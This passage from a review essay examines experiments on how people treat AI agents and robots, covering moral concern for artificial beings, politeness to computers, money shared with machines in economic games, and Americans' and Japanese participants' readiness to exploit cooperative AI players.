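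Van Zalk takes the result to show that people tended to treat virtual agents as social beings. But they may have cared less about the agent than about the rule, or they may have wanted to show the other human how the game ought to be played. Throwing to the agent was also a way to make an exchange between two people less dull. The experiment does establish that people will make up for a machine's exclusion even when it hasn't begged for anything. A social norm can apply to a player with hardly any human features, as long as it has a role usually filled by a human.

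### Comparing eleven features

A machine that pleads usually also talks, seems to want something and has some sort of appearance, so the effects of these features are hard to separate. *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (Ladak, Harris and Anthis, 2024) compared such features using a conjoint experiment, a market research method in which people choose between options with randomly mixed features. Each of 1,163 US participants, recruited through Prolific, saw 13 pairs of imaginary "artificial beings" and picked the one in each pair that it would be more morally wrong to harm.

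The descriptions used eleven features, and each participant saw seven of them. For example, a being might express emotions "to a great extent", cooperate with humans "somewhat", and have no physical body. A computer picked these levels at random for every pair.

A single choice reveals little, because the two beings usually differ in several ways at once. But over the 15,119 choices in the experiment, beings that express a lot of emotion had, on average, the same mix of bodies, intelligence and other features as beings that express none. The researchers could therefore compare how often participants picked each kind. If people chose very emotional beings 61% of the time and unemotional ones 39% of the time, the effect of emotion would be 22 percentage points, whatever the other features contributed. (The two percentages are invented, but the difference is about what the researchers found.)

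Every feature made participants more likely to pick a being as the one more wrong to harm. The table shows the increase for each feature in percentage points.

| Feature | Comparison | Effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgements | To a great extent, against not at all | 23.7 |
| Expresses emotions | To a great extent, against not at all | 22.1 |
| Recognises emotions | To a great extent, against not at all | 18.4 |
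| Cooperates with humans | To a great extent, against not at all | 17.6 |
| Human-like body | Against no body | 15.9 |
| Tries to avoid damage | To a great extent, against not at all | 12.2 |
| Communicates in human language | To a great extent, against not at all | 11.3 |
| Acts autonomously | To a great extent, against not at all | 10.6 |
| Exists for social companionship | Against three other purposes | 8.2 to 11.5 |
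| Runs a complex program | To a great extent, against not at all | 9.1 |
| Uses intelligence | To a great extent, against somewhat | 8.4 |
| Robot-like body | Against no body | 6.6 |

Moral judgement and emotion expression had the largest effects, and the difference between them could be due to chance. Ladak and colleagues group these two with emotion recognition and cooperation as "prosocial" features. They suggest that people see AIs as threatening and grant them moral concern only if they mean well. If concern depended only on whether an AI can be hurt, its efforts to avoid damage should matter more than its moral judgement, but they mattered about half as much.

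Emotion expression doesn't fit the prosocial group very well, however, because an AI that expresses anger is also expressing emotion. Participants may have cared about emotion because they took it as a sign that the AI has feelings. If so, one of the two largest effects has nothing to do with good intentions.

The researchers wrote that a being "expresses emotions", never that it feels them, so that people who think no machine can feel could still answer. But other participants could have read "expresses" as "feels". A conjoint design estimates the effect of each described feature, and that estimate includes the effect of anything people infer from the feature.

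The human-like body raises the same difficulty. Ladak and colleagues doubt that the body had its effect by suggesting a mind, because the descriptions already included other signs of one. They suggest that people are simply biased towards things that look human. But in the later study of Emma, the imaginary AI colleague, a lifelike robot body increased people's belief that Emma had feelings.

Participants also had to choose one of the two beings every time. Someone who thinks harming an AI is never wrong would still have had to pick one, and would presumably have picked whichever seemed more like a person. The effects therefore show which AIs people put ahead of others, but they don't measure how wrong people think it is to harm any of them. The harm was also hypothetical, so participants gave up nothing by condemning it.

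### Social rules without thinking

The best-known explanation of such reactions is that people treat computers as social actors. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, reviewed experiments in which people applied gender stereotypes and other social habits to computers, and concluded that people do this "mindlessly". For example, a person who thanks a voice assistant for an answer does so out of habit, without deciding that it deserves thanks.

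*The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) describes Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass's evolutionary argument for this account. They argue that for nearly all of human history, only living things behaved socially, and most of those were people, so brains evolved to respond to social behaviour quickly and automatically. Praise from a computer therefore sets off the same response as praise from a person, whatever the recipient knows about computers. Nass and his colleagues distinguished this response from anthropomorphism, which they took to be a conscious belief that a machine has human characteristics. In their view, the social response comes first and doesn't require that belief.

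A classic 1994 experiment tested whether people are polite to computers. People tend to be kinder about a lesson when the teacher asks for their opinion than when someone else does. A desktop computer taught participants some facts, tested them, and praised its own teaching. Some participants then rated the computer on that same machine, while others rated it on an identical machine in the next room. The average rating was 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other, as if people were sparing the computer's feelings.

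Heyselaar repeated the procedure with 132 participants, using the original scripts. This time the average was 5.7 on both machines. Heyselaar concludes that people treat a technology as a social actor only while it is new. In the early 1990s, even people who used computers daily mostly wrote documents and emails, and a computer that commented on its own performance was new to them.

It is unclear why the effect didn't appear. Heyselaar tested only one technology, an old one, so the experiment couldn't show that novelty makes a difference. The original study had only ten people in each group, so its result could have been a fluke. Heyselaar also mentions that modern participants may assume all computers share data over the internet, and so may have been polite on both machines. Both scores are close to the 5.6 that the original participants gave when they were supposedly being polite, which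 fits this explanation, but ratings collected almost 30 years apart aren't really comparable.

*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) argues that the account should still apply to chatbots because they are new and give much stronger social cues than desktop computers. That is a reasonable guess, but if the effect depends on novelty, it should already be wearing off among people who use chatbots every day.

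*Comparing discriminatory behavior against AI and humans* (Zhuang, Deschrijver and colleagues, 2025) offers more recent support. Its 500 participants guessed whether a briefly shown cloud of dots contained more or fewer than a given number. They then learned whether another agent had made the same guess, and divided resources between recipients. The task comes close to an economic game, but participants' own pay wasn't at stake. They favoured agents that had agreed with them, to practically the same degree whether the instructions called the agent a human or an AI. Trust in AI and familiarity with it made no difference.

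Zhuang and colleagues had expected people to discriminate more against AIs, and they interpreted the result as support for the social-actors account. But the two sets of instructions differed only in the words "human" and "AI agent", and they told participants almost nothing else about the recipient. Participants may have chosen a rule for dividing the points and paid little attention to who would get them.

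### Belief in a mind first

According to the rival account, a cue changes how people act by changing what they believe. *Robots and AI are not one moral category* (2026) summarises the idea that people infer a mind from cues and that these inferences shape their moral judgements. For example, when a robot cries out, a participant comes to think that it may be frightened, and frightening it then seems wrong. This account requires anthropomorphism, because the participant has to attribute a feeling to the robot before they can feel concern for it.

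*Sentient AI in robots and agents* (2026) lists three things that encourage anthropomorphism. People know far more about humans than about machines and use that knowledge to fill in gaps. They also want company, and they want to understand and control things that behave unpredictably. The wish to understand might explain why people paused longest over the businesslike robot that suddenly begged, because its begging made no sense unless it had thoughts or feelings.

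Harm may also affect how much of a mind people see in a robot. Psychologists have found that people sometimes credit a robot with more of a mind after seeing someone harm it on purpose. *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* (2024) reports mixed effects. Its participants remained quite unconvinced that the robot could feel much pain, even when it could detect and simulate emotions and even when the harm had led them to see more of a mind in it.

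### People who deny that the machine feels anything

If people apply social rules to machines without thinking, those who say that a machine feels nothing should hold back from harming it as often as everyone else who sees the same cues, such as the machine pleading. If people hold back only when they believe the machine can feel, those who say it feels nothing should harm it, and a cue should change what they do only if it changes that belief.

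The virtual Milgram experiment is the strongest evidence against the belief-first account. Its participants had no serious doubt that the character was an animation, yet some still stopped, stalled or tried to help it. The AI Harm Game is also evidence against the account, because at least some participants who rated the chatbot's capacity to suffer at or near zero gave up money to spare it.

But people don't seem to be acting mindlessly either. If they responded automatically to pleading words, the response should have persisted when they were told that the chatbot's replies were old text, and in the AI Harm Game it apparently didn't. The students who left the robot on could explain why, citing its fear or its will. Most people who heard the robot's plea switched it off, and among those with strongly negative attitudes to robots, the plea made no clear difference to how long they took.

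People may hold back when something appears to react to what they have just done to it, even if they are sure that there is no feeling behind the reaction. An actor had recorded the lines of Slater's character in advance, so they were no more spontaneous than the old replies in the AI Harm Game. But the character looked at participants and screamed when they pressed the button. The evidence fits this explanation better than the simple version of either account, although nobody has yet varied responsiveness while keeping everything else the same.

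Slater and colleagues suggest that participants knew explicitly that nobody was in pain, while everything they saw and heard gave them "implicit knowledge" that they were causing distress. This other interpretation would partly preserve the belief-first account. If implicit knowledge counts as belief, people who held back did believe the character was suffering, even if they wouldn't admit it. But almost any act of restraint could then serve as proof of a hidden belief. Testing the idea requires a measure of implicit belief that doesn't depend on whether people held back.

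Stated beliefs are easier to check. Ladak and colleagues asked all 1,163 participants in the conjoint experiment whether artificial beings could ever experience pain or pleasure, but didn't use the answers in their main analysis. Their data are public, so anyone could test whether participants who answered "definitely not" still judged it more wrong to harm an AI that expressed emotion. If emotional expression affected their judgments as much as everyone else's, it would be hard to argue that emotional cues work only by persuading people that a machine can feel.

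## Giving money to a machine

In the experiments with faces and pleas, people gave up almost nothing by sparing a machine. When people divide money with an AI player, every dollar they give it comes out of their own pay, and most researchers don't tell them where that dollar goes.

### Who gets the $5

Suppose a dictator gives away half of $10. If the recipient is a human, or a program whose earnings go to another participant, two people end up with $5 each. If nobody collects the program's earnings, the dictator has in effect donated $5 to the research budget.

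The payoffs on the screen can also mislead someone who just wants people to earn as much as possible. Suppose you can choose either $10 for yourself and $2 for the other player, or $8 for each of you. With a human partner, the second option costs you $2 and gives the other person $6 more, which raises your combined earnings from $12 to $16. With a machine partner whose money nobody collects, the second option only reduces what people earn from $10 to $8.

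*Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) reviews the instructions of 160 earlier experiments with machine players. In 132 experiments, the instructions did not specify what happened to the machine's earnings. In 14, participants read that the machine itself earned the money, and in five, that nobody did. Only nine experiments paid the money to a person, who was the machine's programmer in two and someone uninvolved in seven.

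### Six versions of the same choice

To find out how much these differences matter, von Schenk and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,198 people in the US, recruited through Prolific. Of these, 899 made the decisions the researchers analysed. Each faced 30 choices between two ways of dividing money with a partner, one of which was better for the participant. The researchers picked one of the 30 at random and paid it out.

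About a third of these participants played a dictator game. The others moved second in a game similar to the trust game, in which the first player either accepts a fixed division or lets the second player choose between two other divisions. When the first player was a machine, it was a program trained to imitate human first players.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to six groups. One group played with a human, and the other five played with a machine and each received different instructions about the machine's earnings. The table shows how often each group chose the less selfish option, with both games combined.

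| Partner and instructions about its money | Less selfish choices |
|---|---|
| Human, who keeps the money | 29.9% |
| Machine, whose money goes to another participant | 24.3% |
| Machine, whose money goes to its programmer | 23.5% |
| Machine, with no information about its money | 14.5% |
| Machine, which earns the money itself | 13.4% |
| Machine, whose money goes to nobody | 9.4% |

In the dictator game, participants were almost twice as willing to share with a machine when told that another participant would get its money as when given no information, according to *Sample Project*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the same experiment.

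Participants shared two and a half times as often when the instructions named the programmer. The "programmer" was one of the experimenters, who kept the money for the research budget, and money that nobody earned presumably stayed in that budget too. Participants therefore seem to have responded more to the idea of paying a person than to where the money really went.

Participants also shared about six percentage points less with a person behind a machine than with a person they played directly, even though a human was supposed to receive the money in both cases. Von Schenk and colleagues suggest that a machine in between makes the other person feel more distant.

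The last two rows of the table come closest to measuring concern for the machine itself. No person gets the money in either case, but participants shared 13.4% of the time when the machine "earned" it and 9.4% when nobody did. If that four-point difference reflects concern for the machine, the concern is small. Some participants may also have suspected that a machine's earnings go to a company.

Even this small amount of sharing may have had little to do with the machine. When no person would benefit, and sharing gave the partner more without raising the total on the screen, participants shared only 3% to 5% of the time. Von Schenk and colleagues attribute this to confusion or to wanting to look good to the experimenter. Participants shared more often when sharing raised the on-screen total, even though nobody would receive the machine's part of it.

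The researchers also estimated how much participants would pay to help a partner who had less than they did. Their model assumes that such a participant values a division at

(1 − β) × own money + β × partner's money,

so β is the weight on the partner's money. Giving up £x to add £1 for the partner is worthwhile as long as (1 − β) × x is less than β, which means that the most the participant would pay is β / (1 − β). For a human partner, β was 0.35, and participants would pay about 53 pence to give the partner another pound. They would pay about 31 pence if a person stood behind the machine. If no person did, or if the instructions didn't mention the money, β was close to zero and they would pay next to nothing.

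Gratitude followed the same pattern. After a kind first move, participants gave more weight to their partner's earnings if the partner was a human or a machine earning money for a person. They did not reward a kind move by a machine when no person received its earnings.

The researchers also sorted participants into types by their choices. The share they labelled "spiteful" rose from 11% with human partners to 55% with machines whose money went to nobody. The label fits poorly when there is nobody to spite, and most of these participants were probably just taking the better-paid option, since few in that group gave up money of their own to reduce the machine's payoff.

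### Convenient beliefs about the money

After the game, participants wrote down what they thought happened to the machine's earnings. Of those who had received no information, 41.9% thought nobody got the money, and 3.8% thought the experimenter kept it.

Von Schenk and colleagues then showed the same instructions to 150 people who didn't play. Only 18.2% of them thought nobody got the money, while 21.4% thought the experimenter kept it. The researchers conclude that players believed what suited them, because keeping the money is easier to justify if nobody else would have had it. That's plausible, but a different assistant classified the answers in each study, so part of the difference could come from how each assistant read vague answers.

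These beliefs complicate the many experiments that give participants no information. A participant who keeps everything may have sincerely believed that nobody would lose by it, or may have come to believe this while looking for an excuse. Someone who wants to take money from a chatbot may likewise decide that it has no feelings because that belief is convenient. A researcher who asks only after the game can't tell whether the belief came before the choice.

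Most people don't think machines want money. Von Schenk and colleagues cite a survey in which 299 people rated, from 0 to 100, how far they agreed that machines need or desire money. The average was 26, compared with 83 for humans. Agreement averaged 65 for the weaker statement that machines behave as if they desire money because someone programmed them to.

### When ChatGPT decides for a person

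In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) report an experiment with 3,552 participants, of whom 2,905 played games and 647 tried to tell ChatGPT's decisions from human ones. In some games, an early version of ChatGPT decided for one of the two players, but that player still received the money. Anyone who gave less because ChatGPT was deciding was therefore giving less to a person.

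Participants gave less and trusted less when they knew that ChatGPT was deciding for their partner. As proposers in the ultimatum game, they offered an average of 4.53 units out of 10, compared with 4.81 when the human partner would decide. In the trust game, 62% trusted a partner represented by ChatGPT, compared with 74% for a partner who decided for themselves. Trustees who had received six units returned 2.35 of them if ChatGPT had made the decision to trust, and 2.55 if the partner had. Participants also cooperated less in a prisoner's dilemma.

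Proposers and investors may just have acted on what they expected ChatGPT to do. If so, they guessed well, because this version accepted lower offers than people did and returned little, though it often trusted others.

Trustees didn't have to guess their partner's move, which was already settled, and every unit they returned went to a human. Dvorak and colleagues' index of how far participants' choices reflected reciprocity was almost the same for ChatGPT (0.62) as for humans (0.63). This counts against the explanation that trustees felt less gratitude because the person hadn't chosen to trust them. In a questionnaire, participants said they cared less about equality when an AI decided for the other person, which fits what the trustees did.

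Some of the reaction was probably uncertainty about what ChatGPT would do. In another game, two players each picked one of five planets and earned more if they picked the same one, so the best plan was to pick the planet the partner was likely to pick. When the partner was human, 69% of players chose the most popular planet, compared with 60% when the partner was ChatGPT. Unkindness is an unlikely explanation for the difference, because nobody gains by failing to match.

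Resentment of partners who handed their decisions to a machine doesn't explain much either. Participants were about equally generous in groups where the partner chose to delegate and in groups where ChatGPT took over at random. They also delegated about 40% of their own decisions when they could.

Participants who didn't know whether ChatGPT was deciding treated their partner as they would a human. They expected a good deal of delegation, and their partners delegated 41% of decisions. If participants had taken that likelihood into account, they should have shown roughly two-fifths of the drop seen when they knew ChatGPT was deciding. Instead, the researchers' overall index of how well participants' choices paid was slightly higher than with a known human (0.71 compared with 0.69), a difference that could be due to chance.

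Dvorak and colleagues conclude that people who are unsure whether they are dealing with a person act as if they are. The experiment's format may also have contributed, because participants who knew ChatGPT was in use made two decisions in a row, one for a human and one for the AI, which could have suggested to them that the two should differ. Participants made only one decision when its use was hidden. The format can't fully explain the lower generosity through a machine, though, because von Schenk and colleagues also found it with a separate group for each kind of partner.

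Trustees also return less to bots than to humans in simpler experiments. Upadhyaya and Galizzi reported this in 2023 from a trust game with 539 participants. Such a gap is hard to interpret unless participants know whether anyone collects the bot's share.

### Gifts to robots and computers

Some people give money to machines that have no obvious use for it. In *Dictator game decisions with robot recipients*, Dev, de Kleijn and Mukherjee (2026) showed 451 students in India and the Netherlands pictures of 18 robots, including the humanoid Sophia, a robot dog and a surgical robot. Participants rated the robots and decided how much of a small sum, such as €10, to give each one.

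With imaginary money, students gave the robots about 48% on average. A new group of 70 students played for real money, with one of their 18 decisions paid out, and gave about 35%. In experiments with human recipients, dictators give about 28% to 30% on average. Dev and colleagues tested only students and had no human recipients for comparison, so their results don't establish that people are kinder to robots than to one another.

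The earlier version asked participants how much to give, as though giving something were expected, and Dev and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the gifts. In their last study, they first asked, "Would you like to give money to this robot?" and only participants who said yes chose an amount. The average gift fell to 18%, again with real money.

Participants agreed to give in about 39% of these decisions. If the average gift of 18% counts refusals as zero, the average when participants did give must have been about 46%, or nearly half the money. Across the studies, participants also tended to give something to every robot or nothing to any of them. Both patterns suggest many people were following a rule such as "split it evenly", although they gave more to some robots than to others.

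The best predictor of a gift was how likeable the participant found the robot. Likeability covered how friendly or creepy the robot seemed and whether the participant would want to touch or own it. How human-like the robot seemed had less than half as strong an effect. The human-likeness score included whether the robot could feel emotions, so belief in a robot's feelings may have influenced gifts somewhat, but fondness for the robot seems to have mattered more.

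None of these experiments used a language model as the recipient. The robots were only pictures, and in Dvorak and colleagues' games ChatGPT made decisions but received no money. People might give a different amount to a talkative chatbot in a dictator game, especially if it asked for the money.

Older research treated giving money to computer players mainly as evidence of confusion. Some people who give money to a computer may have misunderstood the game, so some of the giving between humans may also be a mistake. *Sharing Money With Humans Versus Computers* (Nielsen, Thielmann and colleagues, 2022) reports three studies that tested this by having participants play with humans or with a computer. One used a dictator game with 468 participants. The other two, with 313 each, used a public goods game, in which players put money into a common pot that the experimenter enlarges and divides among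 them.

People who gave more to the computer also tended to give more to humans, as expected if some people misunderstand both games. But participants who gave to the computer also said that they had acted as if they were playing with humans. This is an unusual kind of confusion, because someone can act this way while knowing that the other player is a computer. Nielsen and colleagues conclude that both confusion and real generosity contribute to giving.

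*The effect of conversation on altruism* also measured a personality trait called Honesty-Humility, a tendency to be fair and honest with others even when one could exploit them without fear of retaliation. It reports that this trait predicts giving in dictator games between humans better than other common personality measures do. If the trait mattered only with human partners, it would help separate real generosity from mistakes. The results didn't show this clearly, because the trait's effect varied both within and between the games. *Kindly Confused*, an earlier conference poster by Nielsen, Thielmann and colleagues (2021), reported that "social" variables predicted cooperation with computers too. So people who are generous to humans may also be somewhat generous to computers, perhaps out of habit.

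### Habit, self-image and concern

Economists have a simple way to describe a habit of fair division. In the model that Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, use, breaking a social norm has a psychological cost that grows with the square of the distance from the norm. The usual norm in a dictator game is an equal split. With $10 to divide, a dictator who gives an amount g of up to $5 gets a satisfaction of

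(10 − g) − γ × (5 − g)²,

where γ measures how much the dictator minds breaking the norm. If γ is 0.25, the best gift is $3. It leaves the dictator with $7 and a psychological cost of $1, for a total of 6, whereas keeping everything gives 3.75 and an equal split gives 5.

This formula doesn't include the recipient's welfare. A person like this gives $3 to a human, a robot or a simple appliance if they feel the norm applies. The near-equal gifts to robots fit this account well, and so do the participants who played with a computer as if it were human. But the norm seems to have stopped influencing most of von Schenk and colleagues' participants once they knew that nobody would get the money.

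Other people may share because they don't want to feel greedy. This concern for self-image could also explain why participants found it convenient to believe that nobody got the machine's earnings, since people who don't mind feeling greedy don't need an excuse. But it would explain gifts to a machine only if keeping the money felt greedy, and apparently few people felt that way when nobody would lose by it. Keeping money that no one else would have received hardly looks greedy, whereas pressing a button marked "Harm" in the AI Harm Game while a chatbot begs for mercy looks cruel even if nobody suffers.

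None of these experiments gave the machine a use for money. The evidence that people care about the machine would be stronger if they gave more when the money did more for it. For instance, a researcher could let each dollar buy a chatbot another hour of running time, and compare the gifts with those to an identical chatbot that had no use for money. The researcher could also ask participants beforehand whether the chatbot has any experiences, to see whether those who say no still give more when the chatbot can use the money.

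Giving nothing shows very little about a person's kindness when nobody loses by it, since a kind person might do so as readily as a selfish one. It also doesn't show that the person believes the machine isn't conscious. Someone certain that a chatbot had a rich inner life could still keep all $10, reasoning that $5 is no use to a chatbot with no bank account and nothing to buy, and yet might refuse to press "Harm" for any amount of money.

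## Exploiting AI players that are expected to cooperate

In a trust game or a prisoner's dilemma, an AI player can risk its own payoff by cooperating, whereas the recipient in a dictator game does nothing to earn a share of the money. A participant who takes the larger sum when the AI player cooperates exploits it. Americans exploit AI players much more readily than they exploit humans, even when they expect both to cooperate equally often. This behaviour is the strongest evidence against the idea that people are generally reluctant to harm AI players.

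### Distrust and exploitation

People who cooperate less with a machine than with a human may distrust the machine, or they may be taking advantage of it because they expect it to cooperate. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) tested these two explanations against each other.

Choices alone can't separate the two. The table gives the payoffs in the researchers' prisoner's dilemma, in points worth two cents each.

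| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | You 70, partner 70 | You 0, partner 100 |
| **You defect** | You 100, partner 0 | You 30, partner 30 |

Karpus and colleagues also asked participants what they thought their partner would do, because that affects whether defecting is self-protection or exploitation. If you expect your partner to defect, you protect yourself by defecting too, since you get 30 points instead of nothing. Defecting against a partner you expect to cooperate earns you an extra 30 points (60 cents) and leaves your partner with 70 fewer.

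The researchers ran nine experiments with 1,975 people in the US, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person played one game, once, and knew whether the partner was an anonymous human or an AI player. The AI player was a very simple program that cooperated with the same probability as earlier human participants in that role. Most participants read that the AI "makes its own choices" and that its developers wanted it to be sensitive to the outcomes of its decisions, much as humans are.

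### What participants expected and what they did

The first four experiments used standard games, including a simplified trust game. In that game, the first player could either end it with 30 points each or let the second player choose between 70 points each and 100 points for the second player alone.

| Game and role | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI |
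|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 56% | 55% | 74% | 78% |
| Trust game, second player | 79% | 83% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 59% | 52% | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 67% | 70% | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 78% | 79% | 86% | 80% |

None of the differences in expectations was statistically significant. Behaviour differed most among second players in the trust game, where three quarters repaid a human but only a third repaid an AI. Distrust can't explain this, because second players already knew that their partner had cooperated.

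First players cooperated with the AI about as often as with a human. This shows that they trusted the AI, but it is little evidence of whether they cared what happened to it, because a first player who expects the AI to cooperate in return can expect 70 points from cooperating and only 30 from not cooperating.

In the prisoner's dilemma, most of the machine penalty (the amount by which people cooperate less with a machine than with a human in the same game) came from exploitation rather than distrust. Among participants who expected their partner to defect, 7 of 41 cooperated with a human and 8 of 49 with an AI, about one in six in each case. Among those who expected cooperation, 71% cooperated with a human and 54% with an AI. If participants had expected the AI to cooperate as often as a human but had otherwise behaved the same, cooperation with the AI would have risen only from 36% to about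 38%, still well short of the 49% for humans.

Chicken is useful for testing whether distrust explains why people cooperated less with the AI. If both players defect, both get nothing, while a player who cooperates with a defector gets 20 points. Someone who expects the AI to defect should therefore cooperate, so widespread distrust would have increased cooperation with the AI.

Participants exploited machines when doing so earned them more points, and the Stag Hunt results suggest that they weren't mainly trying to beat the AI. In Stag Hunt, a player who defects gets 50 points whatever the partner does, while a player who cooperates gets 100 if the partner also cooperates and nothing otherwise. Defecting against a cooperator puts a player 50 points ahead of the partner but leaves the player with 50 fewer points than cooperating would. If participants had mainly wanted to beat the AI, many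 would have defected anyway. Instead, 80% cooperated with the AI, which was not significantly fewer than the 86% who cooperated with a human.

The results for the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken are weaker than they appear in the table. Karpus and colleagues used one-sided tests, which can detect a difference in only one direction. Both results would narrowly miss the 5% significance threshold in the more usual two-sided test. The trust game result is far too large to plausibly be due to chance.

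Participants may also have expected the AI to make human-like choices because the instructions said that developers want an AI to weigh outcomes as humans do. In four further experiments, the researchers dropped this description for half of the participants. These participants still didn't expect the AI to be less cooperative than a human, and they still exploited it in the trust game. In Chicken, cooperation was higher than before, which the researchers attributed partly to weaker exploitation and partly to people being more cautious and cooperative during the COVID-19 pandemic.

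Many players also chose not to exploit the AI. In the original trust game, 26 of the 77 second players who faced an AI gave up 60 cents to repay it, which is 12 times the bonus for one press of the "Harm" button in the AI Harm Game. They had no selfish reason to do this, because the game ended after their choice, and the program showed no sign of pain that they could react to. Some may have been following a fairness norm (a shared expectation about how gains should be divided or cooperation repaid), and others may have wanted to raise the total on the screen from 100 points to 140.

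### Repaying a kind move

A first player who cooperates in the trust game may just be hoping to get 70 points instead of 30, and people may not feel they owe much to a partner who was only after money. Karpus and colleagues designed a game, Reciprocity, to remove that excuse.

Player one can end the game or pass the decision to player two. Player two can then take a safe payoff or pass the decision back, which is risky and can't earn player two anything extra. If player two passes it back, player one either splits the money evenly, at $1 each, or takes $2 and leaves player two with nothing. Passing the decision back is therefore an act of kindness, and player one knows this when making the final choice.

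At the first move, 91% of participants passed the decision to an AI partner and 86% passed it to a human partner. Passing it on makes sense only if you expect your partner to be kind. Among participants who got the decision back, 43% of those paired with a human split the money, compared with 22% of those paired with an AI. These groups were small (49 and 51 people), but the difference is in the same direction as in the trust game and about half as large.

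Karpus and colleagues suggest that people feel less indebted to a machine that cooperates because they think it just does what its designers built or trained it to do. They see a human's cooperation as a sacrifice by someone who could have put their own interests first. On this account, people's sense of debt depends on whether they think the machine had a real choice, which is separate from whether it can feel. Someone could believe that a machine was conscious and still feel no debt to it if they thought it couldn't have acted otherwise.

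The researchers also considered whether participants treated the AI as a member of an out-group, a group they don't belong to. People cooperate less with outsiders, but earlier research suggests this is because they expect less cooperation from them. Participants here expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from a human, so suspicion of outsiders doesn't explain their behavior well.

### Guilt towards machines

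Guilt might be what stops people from exploiting each other, but two earlier papers concluded that people don't feel it toward machines (de Melo and Gratch, 2015; de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2016). The 2015 paper also concluded that people do feel envy toward machines. Someone who feels envy but not guilt would mind a machine ending up with more money than they had, but wouldn't mind taking more than the machine.

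In most of Karpus and colleagues' results, people felt less guilty about exploiting an AI than a human. After each game, participants rated their guilt about the outcome from 0 (not at all) to 6 (very). In the Reciprocity game, people who had taken all the money felt significantly less guilty if their partner was an AI. Among Americans who had exploited a cooperating partner in the trust game or the prisoner's dilemma, guilt averaged 1.5 if the partner was human and 0.7 if it was an AI.

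Americans felt less guilty about exploiting machines than humans, but they didn't feel very guilty about exploiting humans either. The guilt averages cover only people who exploited their partner. In the trust game, a quarter of second players exploited a human, while two thirds exploited an AI. The people most prone to guilt had presumably repaid the human, so those who didn't were probably less prone to guilt than most. They still reported more guilt than the people who exploited an AI. If everyone had been made to exploit their partner, the difference in guilt might well have been larger.

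It isn't clear that guilt influenced anyone's choice. Participants rated their feelings only after seeing the outcome, and someone who has just taken the money has a reason to play down any guilt. The ratings are also about taking points, and a person who feels no guilt about leaving a program with zero points might feel very guilty about making it beg.

### Japan and the United States

The American results don't hold everywhere. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared them with the 604 Americans who had played earlier. They translated the instructions into Japanese and paid similar amounts in yen.

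In the trust game, second players in Japan repaid the AI 56% of the time and a human 66% of the time. In the US, they repaid the AI 34% of the time and a human 75% of the time. In the prisoner's dilemma, Japanese participants cooperated with humans and AIs at about the same rate (41% and 42%), while American participants cooperated 13 percentage points less often with AIs than with humans.

Higher expectations of the AI don't explain why Japanese participants cooperated with it more than Americans did. In the trust game, 70% of second players in Japan had expected the AI to cooperate, compared with 83% in the US. Among participants who predicted that the AI would cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, the Japanese were also less confident in that prediction than the Americans.

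The paper's abstract overstates the result when it describes exploitation as "absent in Japan". The researchers measured exploitation across the two games by combining second players in the trust game with people who expected cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. In this combined group, 69% cooperated with a human and 61% with an AI. That eight-point gap could be due to chance, but the study was too small to rule out a real difference. The researchers calculated that they had only a 23% chance of detecting a real gap of that size.

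There is better evidence that Japanese participants exploited the AI less than Americans did, though it comes mainly from the trust game. In the prisoner's dilemma alone, the difference between the countries could be due to chance. Another weakness is that the Americans played in 2019 and the Japanese in 2021, after the pandemic had begun. But Americans who played the trust game during the pandemic in 2020 were still keen to exploit the AI, so timing is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

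Japanese participants also felt worse than Americans about exploiting the AI. Their guilt averaged 2.5 out of 6, compared with 0.7 in the US, and was higher than the 1.5 Americans reported after exploiting a human. They were also angrier (0.9 against 0.1) and more disappointed (1.1 against 0.1). They felt less happy, less victorious and less relieved, but only by about half a point to a point. Their happiness still averaged 5.1 out of 6, so most of them were clearly pleased with the money.

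National differences in how people use rating scales can't explain why Americans felt differently about exploiting humans and exploiting AIs, while Japanese participants felt similarly about both. The researchers also checked the ratings after mutual cooperation and found that Japanese participants were as ready as Americans to choose extreme answers.

Beliefs about sentience might explain the contrast. Karpus and colleagues cite a study in which people in Japan were more likely than Americans to believe that robots can feel fear, pleasure and pain, and more willing to judge them morally. If Japanese participants cooperated because they thought the AI might have feelings, the result would support the view that people avoid exploiting machines they believe can feel. But the researchers didn't ask their own participants whether the AI could feel anything, so we don't know whether those who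 repaid it were the ones who thought it could. Other possible explanations they mention are that people in Japan worry more about their reputation, even in front of a machine, or more readily imagine a person who benefits from the machine's earnings.

### Taking points without causing pain

It's tempting to conclude that Americans would treat a suffering machine with the same indifference, but the experiments don't support this.

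The AI players in these games didn't speak, and a participant who exploited one saw only the numbers change. In the AI Harm Game, by contrast, the chatbot described being in agony, and participants spared it about half the time.

In most of these games, exploiting the AI didn't leave any human worse off either. In the comparison of Japan and the US, for example, no human received the AI's points, and the instructions didn't suggest that anyone might.

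Karpus and colleagues wrote in 2021 that if people cooperate only to avoid hurting someone's feelings, they should have no qualms about exploiting an AI that has none, and that doing so may even be rational. So considerate people who think the AI can't feel may exploit it as readily as callous people who think it can.

But more than half of Japanese second players and a third of American ones gave up money to repay a program that had no use for it, which is odd if exploiting the AI was so obviously harmless. The program hadn't complained, so they can't have been reacting to signs of pain.

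A researcher could test the two replies in a single experiment in which participants play the trust game with a chatbot. For half of them, the chatbot would protest in distress when they kept all the money, and for the other half it would only acknowledge the result. Within each half, the chatbot's earnings would go to a real person for some participants and to nobody for the rest. If protests reduced exploitation even when nobody received the money, people who exploit silent AI players would be responding to the lack of visible suffering. If exploitation fell only when a real person received the money, participants' indifference to the machine would look more genuine.

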